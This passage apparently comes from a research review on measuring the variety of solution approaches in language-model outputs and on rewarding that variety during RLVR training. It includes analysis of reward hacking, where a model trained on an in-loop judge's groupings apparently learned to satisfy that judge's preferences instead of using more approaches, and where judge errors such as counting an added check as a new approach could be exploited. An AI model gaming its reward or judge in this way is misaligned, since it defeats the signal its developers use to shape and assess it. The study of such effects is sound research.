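These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. RPD did better than full-text embeddings in both studies, and only the later one compared it with bigrams. The tasks also differed, since one was to pick the most extreme pair out of ten or more solutions and the other was to put two ordinary pairs in order. The RPD study also used long reasoning traces, which averaged up to 14,000 tokens for a problem. Summaries may help more with texts of that length than with ordinary solutions to MATH problems.

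### Grouping programs by algorithm

Programs have a formal structure that written mathematics lacks, so structural measures have more to compare. An abstract syntax tree represents a program's grammatical structure, so layout does not affect it, and patterns in it can leave out variable names. A program dependency graph records which steps depend on which values and conditions, so swapping two independent lines leaves it unchanged.

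*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) describes several ways of using this structure. One study used handwritten syntax-tree patterns for each family of algorithms, which worked reliably but limited the study to 11 tasks. Another compared the programs' intermediate states as they ran, which is precise but works only when those states can be compared. A third used plagiarism-detection software. Seonghyeon Lee and colleagues asked a language model whether two programs used the same algorithm, then grouped the programs based on its answers.

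Jangra and Muresan tested two automatic measures on 100 pairs of C++ programs, using the combined verdicts of six language models as the reference. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen different pair as more different than a randomly chosen similar pair, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.66 for dependency graphs and 0.71 for a code embedding model, compared with about 0.85 for the language models with one another. Dependency graphs ignore names and layout but did no better than the embedding model, probably because one algorithm can have many different dependency graphs.

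Training the embedding model on pairs that language models had labelled then raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 in a separate test. With the trained embeddings, human solutions to a problem had an average Vendi score of 14.27, while 50 samples from the most varied model scored 4.84. A gap that large probably reflects some real difference in algorithms. But if the embeddings still respond partly to coding style, they would exaggerate the difference, because the human programs come from many people with their own habits and the samples come from one model.

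The study also labelled each program by its general paradigm, techniques and data structures, using a list of 99 labels. Of the 7,623 pairs in the final collection, 675 (9%) had identical labels, although language models had chosen the pairs for being different. Another 1,672 (22%) differed only in their data structures. Whether these pairs count as different algorithms depends on the definition, as it does for mathematical approaches.

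### When text clusters and judge labels disagree

A researcher might also cluster solutions by their vocabulary and check whether the clusters match the judge's labels. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach on a different task. Its model helps solve logic problems by choosing which variable to split a formula on, and explains each choice in a few sentences. A judge sorted 388 of these explanations by the strategy they mention, such as choosing the variable that occurs most often.

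The researchers separately clustered 2,000 explanations by their words and word pairs, giving more weight to distinctive terms. They tried three to ten clusters and compared the results by silhouette score, which measures how much closer each text is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. A score above 0.5 usually indicates clear clusters, but the best result was 0.088, with ten clusters. The clusters followed recurring vocabulary, such as "positive" and "negative" or "true" and "false", and did not cleanly match the judge's categories.

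Comparing the clusters with the judge's labels can't show which are right. A low silhouette score means that the texts do not form clear groups by vocabulary, but texts that use the same words can still follow distinct strategies. The judge's labels could also be poor. Their kappa with two human experts was 0.45 and 0.48, and the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.37. Many explanations mention several strategies, so assigning each to one category may be a mistake with either method. Settling the matter would require testing both methods on explanations whose strategy people agree on.

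### Where a cheap measure is enough

Bigram overlap is safest to use for detecting near-copies. Two solutions that share almost all their bigrams almost certainly share an approach, so a researcher can send only one of them to the judge. The other should still be counted in the final group, because cov@N depends on group sizes. The overlap threshold needs to be strict, since the decisive step in a long solution may take up only one line.

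A measure that takes little compute can also narrow down what a judge has to read. Jangra and Muresan started with a median of 185 human programs per problem, which make 17,020 pairs. They used dependency graphs and embeddings to pick programs that were far apart, then added a few at random, which left a median of 19. They sent only the three most promising pairs to language models. This works for finding one good pair per problem, which was their aim, but it would not work for a count, because the first stage can discard a rare approach that looks like a common one.

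For a small, fixed set of known techniques, such as the algorithms for a single programming task, hand-written patterns may be better than a judge. The first tier of the ranking test suggests that a text measure is often adequate for telling only whether a batch contains one approach or several, provided that the solutions come from the same model and prompt. Using a text measure to compare the number of approaches in solutions from two different models is much riskier, because any difference in style affects the score.

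The measures can also help to check a judge by pointing to the pairs that people should read. Two kinds of disagreement are worth reviewing:

- The judge grouped the solutions together, but their distance is among the largest for that problem. The judge may have merged two approaches, or one solution may be a paraphrase.
- The judge separated the solutions, but their distance is among the smallest. The judge may have split one approach over a detail, or the solutions may differ in one important line.

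In the quadratic example, a judge that grouped A with B and kept C separate would be right, but both kinds of disagreement would still occur. Reviewers can expect many such false alarms.

Bigram distance will also miss errors where the judge counts a paraphrase as a separate approach because of its wording, since the distance is large too. RPD or a comparison of summaries is more likely to catch these errors, because each removes much of the wording before comparing.

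Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the unflagged pairs, and to weight the results. Suppose the check flags 200 of 2,000 pairs, and reviewers read 100 flagged pairs and 100 unflagged ones. They find 30 errors among the flagged pairs and 5 among the unflagged. The error rate among the pairs they read is 17.5%, but the weighted estimate for all 2,000 is (200 × 0.30 + 1,800 × 0.05)/2,000, or 7.5%. By this estimate, the unflagged pairs contain more of the judge's errors (90) than the flagged pairs do (60).

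## What happens when the count becomes a training reward

If RLVR narrows the range of approaches a model uses, an obvious remedy is to reward variety during training. Researchers have based this reward on differences in the text, using the measures in the previous section, or on how a judge groups the solutions. A measure used as a reward needs to be more reliable than one used only for evaluation. Training makes a model repeat whatever earns reward, so a judging mistake that is rare at first can become common.

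### How the groups enter the reward

Most of the studies below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several rollouts for a problem, and each one earns a reward r of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts this into an advantage,

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts for that problem. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

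This formula ignores which approach a rollout uses. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that an approach used in six correct rollouts therefore gets six times as much total reinforcement as an approach used in one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting feedback loop, in which a solution with a small early lead appears more often, gets more reinforcement and then appears even more often.

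Researchers have used a judge's groups to counter this in several ways. In each formula below, f is the number of rollouts in a solution's group.

- Hu and colleagues multiply each advantage by 1/f^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A larger α favours rare approaches more strongly.
- Lee and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of each correct rollout. They tried 1/√f, 1/f and a smoothed version, √(3/(f + 2)).
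- Orney and colleagues score every set of four rollouts out of eight. The score is the average reward times the number of groups in the set, divided by four. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all 70 sets.

Suppose eight rollouts all solve a quadratic equation correctly. Six use the quadratic formula, one factors and one completes the square, so the correct groups have 6, 1 and 1 members. One of the formula solutions also ends with a check of the roots. The table shows the advantages under the 1/√f bonus in three cases: the judge groups the solutions correctly, it gives the solution with the check its own group, or it puts each of the six formula solutions in its own group.

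| Judge's groups | Total bonus | Five plain formula solutions | Formula solution with a check | Factoring, completing the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 (correct) | 4.45 | −0.58 each | −0.58 | +1.73 each |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5.24 | −0.77 each | +1.29 | +1.29 each |
| Eight groups of one | 8.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, adding a check gets the same bonus as finding a new approach and is much easier. A judge that often counts an added check as a new approach will train the model to add checks to some of its solutions. In the last row, the total bonus is at its highest, but no solution has an advantage over another, so the bonus does not train the model to keep factoring.

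The correctness reward doesn't affect these numbers, because all eight solutions earn it. Making the bonus smaller wouldn't help, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. On problems the model always solves, the judge alone determines what the model learns, and such problems become more common as training succeeds.

The rule from Hu and colleagues, by contrast, has no effect here, because it multiplies the GRPO advantages by a weight and all eight are zero. Their judge affects the update only when the batch also contains wrong answers.

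The rules also differ in how they treat a failed attempt at a new approach. Suppose the rollout that completes the square gets the wrong answer. The set score from Orney and colleagues still gives it an advantage of +0.03, while each of the six correct formula solutions gets −0.02. They intend this result. Hu and colleagues apply their weights to penalties as well as rewards. With α = 0.5, a wrong answer in a group of six keeps 41% of its penalty, while one in a group of its own keeps all of it. Their rule therefore discourages a failed attempt at a rare approach more than a failed attempt at a common one.

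### Rewards for wording, equations and embeddings

Lee and colleagues first tested rewards that don't use a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems for 100 steps with GRPO and with three rewards based on surface measures. Two of these give each correct rollout a bonus, DIVER-TD for sharing little wording with the other rollouts and DIVER-ED for containing equations that the others lack. The third, DQO, rewards the whole batch for the log-determinant of its embeddings.

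The earlier comparison of judges covered the 3B versions, where no surface reward clearly preserved more approaches than GRPO. The next table gives the 7B model's results, along with accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.524 |
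| DIVER-ED | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.573 |

Here all three surface rewards scored about 0.2 below GRPO, although each figure comes from a single training run. The textual and equation measures that DIVER rewards stayed high during training, while the number of approaches fell.

To find out where the textual variety came from, Lee and colleagues split the measure into parts. If a share a of the pairs have the same approach, the average distance over all pairs is

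a × (average distance within approaches) + (1 − a) × (average distance between approaches).

The average can therefore rise because solutions with the same approach grow further apart, because solutions with different approaches grow further apart, or because more pairs have different approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from pairs with the same approach.

That figure depends on how many of the pairs share an approach. If 80% do and rewording increases every distance equally, those pairs will account for 80% of the gain. New approaches can have contributed only a little of the gain, but the result doesn't show that the model varied its wording more within approaches than between them.

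The evidence on equations is better because it doesn't depend on the mix of pairs. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets of four split evenly between two approaches. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in the one-approach sets and stayed fairly stable in the others, so the model had learned to write one approach with more varied algebra.

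Longer training didn't make the surface rewards effective. After 200 steps with the 3B model, cov@16 was 1.45 for both GRPO and DIVER-TD. DQO had a higher cov@16 of 1.59, but its pass@1 was 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO, and the extra 100 steps hadn't improved its accuracy. DQO may have kept more approaches partly because it learned less.

Surface measures can also move in opposite directions. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports results for R1-Zero-Div, an earlier method meant to increase diversity. On 500 MATH problems, 99% of the equations in R1-Zero-Div's correct rollouts were distinct, compared with 42% for the untrained model and 32% for GRPO. But its score for distinct word sequences was 0.33, lower than the untrained model's 0.48 and GRPO's 0.36.

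### A judge inside the training loop

Lee and colleagues then rewarded approaches directly by training Qwen2.5-3B with their three bonuses, using groups from Qwen3.5-35B, the in-loop judge. They measured the results with that judge and with GPT-5.2, a held-out judge not used in training.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | cov@16, held-out GPT judge | cov@16, in-loop Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
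| None (base model) | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| 1/√f bonus | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed bonus | 29.4 | 64.3 | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| 1/f bonus | 29.5 | 66.2 | 1.492 | 1.708 |

Training with the 1/√f bonus lowered cov@16 from the base model's level by 18% under the in-loop judge and 38% under the held-out judge. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 16% and 22%, respectively. Compared with GRPO, the bonus made almost no difference to the in-loop count but made the held-out loss much worse. All three versions trained with a bonus ended 0.29 to 0.36 below GRPO under the held-out judge. Seed-to-seed spread is not available for these versions, but the three results agree, and the gaps are more than three times GRPO's standard deviation over seeds (0.09).

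Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the Qwen judge's particular preferences instead of using more approaches. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen for the base model and for GRPO, but fewer for every version trained with a judge reward. With the 1/√f bonus, GPT-5.2's count became lower than Qwen's within the first few training steps.

This explanation is plausible, but others also fit the numbers. Part of the shift occurs without any judge in training. GPT-5.2's count was 0.27 above Qwen's for the base model, 0.08 above it after GRPO alone, and 0.23 below it with the 1/√f bonus. GRPO alone therefore accounts for 0.19 of the total shift of 0.50.

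A similar reversal appeared between two judges that had no role in training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Claude Sonnet 5 for the base model, but 0.24 fewer for DIVER-TD. Any training that changes how a model writes may shift two judges' counts by different amounts. It would help to know Claude's count for the versions trained with a judge reward, and Qwen's count for DIVER-TD. The case for exploitation would be much stronger if the reversal appeared only with the Qwen judge, and only after training on its verdicts.

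It is also odd for a model that had learned to exploit the Qwen judge to score so poorly with it. The in-loop count differed from GRPO's by only −0.05, +0.08 and +0.01. This may be because the training reward came from batches of up to eight rollouts, while cov@16 came from up to 64 solutions, which the judge groups in two passes. The model could therefore have raised its reward without raising cov@16.

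Whatever the cause, adding either judge's groups to the reward did not preserve the base model's range of approaches. Orney and colleagues also warn that their method may be exploitable, even when the count excludes guesses and nonsense.

### The favourable results

Hu and colleagues report that rewarding rare approaches improved pass@k in mathematics, physics and medicine. Their summary measure, AUC@K, is the average of pass@k over all values of k up to K. The table gives AUC@256 for Qwen2.5-7B. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions, and they used the mathematics ones.

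| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medicine | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Training with the judge's weights did better than GRPO on all four tests and better than no training on three. The gain in medicine was tiny. On AIME, which has 60 problems over the two years, the lead over GRPO amounts to just under four more problems solved on average. With Qwen3-8B, the method also scored higher than two methods that encourage exploration without a judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, its AUC@64 was 0.217, compared with 0.201 and 0.205.

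Their best evidence about approaches comes from an evaluation on 20 AIME problems, with 32 rollouts per problem, in which people did the matching by hand. Reference coverage rose on four problems and tied on the other 16. It rose from two of five approaches to all five on the geometry problem described earlier, and from one of four to three of four on the combinatorics problem. Because no judge was involved in the matching, a model that had only learned to mislead its judge would not have scored higher.

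The comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B before the researchers' own training, not with a version trained by GRPO, so the gain could have come from the judge's weights or from ordinary training. The comparison also didn't hold the number of correct solutions fixed, so greater accuracy alone could have raised the coverage. And if neither model were really better, all four changes would still go the same way by chance one time in eight.

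Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 53,000 mathematics problems. Their method, Poly-EPO, improved pass@k by up to 20% on some tests. With GRPO, pass@k fell below that of the untrained model from about k = 32. Majority voting was at least as accurate with Poly-EPO as with the other methods, even though the votes were spread over more answers.

The number of groups among correct rollouts rose steadily under Poly-EPO and eventually declined under GRPO. But the judge that counted the groups, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also supplied the reward. The in-loop column in the results from Lee and colleagues has the same limitation. The rise could therefore reflect new approaches, exploitation of the judge, or both.

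One of the smaller experiments avoids this problem because it needs no judge to decide whether two solutions differ. The model had to find a pair of numbers x and y that satisfied an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and two solutions counted as different if their numbers differed. GRPO soon settled on a single solution, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. The set score can therefore increase variety when the groups are reliable, although finding different answers is much simpler than finding different approaches.

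Orney and colleagues also used the same judge to test an individual bonus for rare groups. The bonus kept the number of groups roughly flat, and pass@k worsened at large k much as it did under GRPO. This suggests that how the groups enter the reward matters as well as the judge. The bonuses Lee and colleagues tried were also individual.

Some training methods seem to increase the number of approaches without rewarding it. Yeo and colleagues developed EAPO, which guides training by the model's uncertainty about its next words. They compared methods on 27 competition problems, using 32 correct solutions per problem from each method. The average number of approaches was 1.86 before training, 1.74 after GRPO and 2.42 after EAPO. The judge's verdicts did not affect the training, so the model could not adapt to them.

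*FlowBalance*, which also has no judge of approaches in its reward, reports that two correct solutions to an AIME problem used different approaches 22% of the time with its method and 10% of the time with GRPO, in one training run. Fu and colleagues measured their gain of 0.37 approaches over GRPO using groups that they had tested against human labels. These results make it unlikely that every kind of training must narrow the range of approaches a model uses, but they don't show that a judge is a safe source of reward.

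### How pass@k can rise when the groups are wrong

Pass@k can rise because the model has found a new approach, but also because it has become better at an old one.

Counting the distinct solutions in k rollouts doesn't solve this. Suppose that before training, a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct solutions equally between two approaches. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but nine in ten of its correct solutions use the same approach.

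| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 57% | Almost 100% |
| Expected number of approaches in 8 rollouts | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| Chance that two correct solutions use different approaches | 50% | 18% |

d'Aliberti and colleagues give the formulas behind these figures and recommend the measure in the last row, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. *EliteReplay* (2026) counts the correct strategies in k rollouts, so its main measure can rise in the same way as the second row. But it also reports what share of the base model's strategies survive training, which is closer to the question of whether training has removed any.

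Rewards for rarity can also improve pass@k by weakening the training updates. The weights in Hu and colleagues' method never exceed 1. With α = 0.5, they would reduce total reinforcement by 44% in a batch of 16 whose eight correct solutions fell into groups of 6, 1 and 1. A weaker update leaves the model closer to where it started, and the untrained model already had a higher AUC@256 than GRPO on three of the four tests. This can't fully explain Hu and colleagues' results, because their method also matched or exceeded the untrained model on those three tests.

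Cao and colleagues tested whether solutions must be grouped meaningfully for this kind of reward to help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reinforcement for correct solutions in small groups, and compared groups based on the text with random ones. On 90 AIME problems, AUC@128 was 32.6 for GRPO, 34.1 with random groups and 36.2 with text-based groups, so random groups produced about 40% of the gain that text-based groups did. However, a separate GRPO run in their main experiment scored 35.0, and the difference between the two GRPO runs is larger than the gain from random groups. That gain may therefore be noise, and a gain of the same size in a study that uses a judge may also be noise.

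### A partial replication

Cao and colleagues also come closest to replicating the method from Hu and colleagues, reimplementing it with a Qwen2.5-32B judge and α = 0.5. Their own alternative replaces the judge with 27 cues, such as a square-root symbol or the words "Case 1", and groups solutions that contain similar cues.

| Training | AIME, Qwen (AUC@256) | AIME, Llama (AUC@256) | Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen (AUC@128) |
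|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.9 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Judge's groups | 38.3 | 23.1 | 24.4 |
| Groups based on cues | 42.8 | 25.7 | 23.1 |

Training with the judge's groups gave the best results on Humanity's Last Exam but scored slightly below GRPO on AIME with both models. Qwen's shortfall means little because GRPO's scores ranged from 37.6 to 39.9 over three seeds. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam seems to have replicated, but not the gain on AIME.

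The replication was also cheaper than the original and differed in ways that could have weakened the judge. It used 64 rollouts per problem instead of eight, a compressed 32-billion-parameter judge instead of a 72-billion-parameter one, and only 1,000 training problems. Grouping 64 solutions is much harder than grouping eight. Even with this smaller judge, judging increased the time per training step by 62%, compared with 6% for the cues.

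The cues are a list of symbols and phrases, which is a surface measure. Cao and colleagues describe the resulting groups as signs of recurring structure, not as labels for approaches. Grouping by these cues still gave the best pass@k on AIME, so better pass@k is weak evidence that a grouping has captured approaches.

Lee and colleagues compared in-loop and held-out judges at only one model size, as they note, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison.

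### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy did not fall under judge rewards. With each of the three bonuses, pass@1 was nearly two points higher than with GRPO, and pass@32 was about the same or slightly higher. If they had reported only pass@k, their results would have looked mildly favourable.

The baselines differ too. Lee and colleagues started from a base model that used 2.3 approaches by GPT-5.2's count, which left a lot of room for a drop. Hu and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, whose additional training may have already reduced its variety. Their trained model could therefore use more approaches than the model they started from and still use fewer than the original base model.

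Model size may also matter. The 3B model that Lee and colleagues trained may be unable to carry out many alternative approaches, so varying how it presents a solution could be the easier way to earn a bonus. Hu and colleagues trained larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Orney and colleagues report good results with a 4B model, so size is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The quality of the judge is another possible explanation. Hu and colleagues used judges several times larger than the models they trained, and a stronger judge should be harder to mislead. But Lee and colleagues used a judge more than ten times larger than their 3B model, and Orney and colleagues used one about the same size as the model they trained. None of the three studies measured how often its judge wrongly split or merged approaches during training.

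The reward formula may explain more than the judge's size does. When every rollout is correct, the judge's output alone determines the update under the bonuses from Lee and colleagues, while the weights from Hu and colleagues have no effect. The judge's mistakes therefore have many more chances to affect a model trained with the bonuses. Testing this would require training the same model once with each formula, using the same judge, and then having people or a held-out judge count the approaches in equal numbers of correct solutions from each run.

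### When a program can check the approach

For some tasks, code can identify the approach without a judge. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to write programs for optimisation problems. Each response begins with a label that names its strategy, and correct responses with rarer strategies earn a larger bonus. A model could exploit this by changing the label but not the program, so simple rules check the label against the response. A response that fails the check gets no bonus and doesn't affect how rare the other strategies appear.

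d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark on the same principle. It covers five kinds of task, including graph colouring, Python programs and algebra, and a program decides both whether a solution is correct and which known type it belongs to. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on each kind of task. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct solutions became less likely to be of different types. This supports the finding that RLVR narrows a model's range, without relying on a judge, although in some of the tasks a different type means a different answer and not a different approach.

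Their remedy stores one correct example of each type the model finds and keeps training on the stored examples equally, however rarely the model now produces them. It has no reward for variety. With a 0.5B model, the best version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to an ordinary RLVR baseline and nearly doubled the effective number of types. Other methods for increasing diversity helped on some tasks but not consistently. Applying the remedy to written mathematics would again require a judge to decide whether a new solution belongs to a type already stored.
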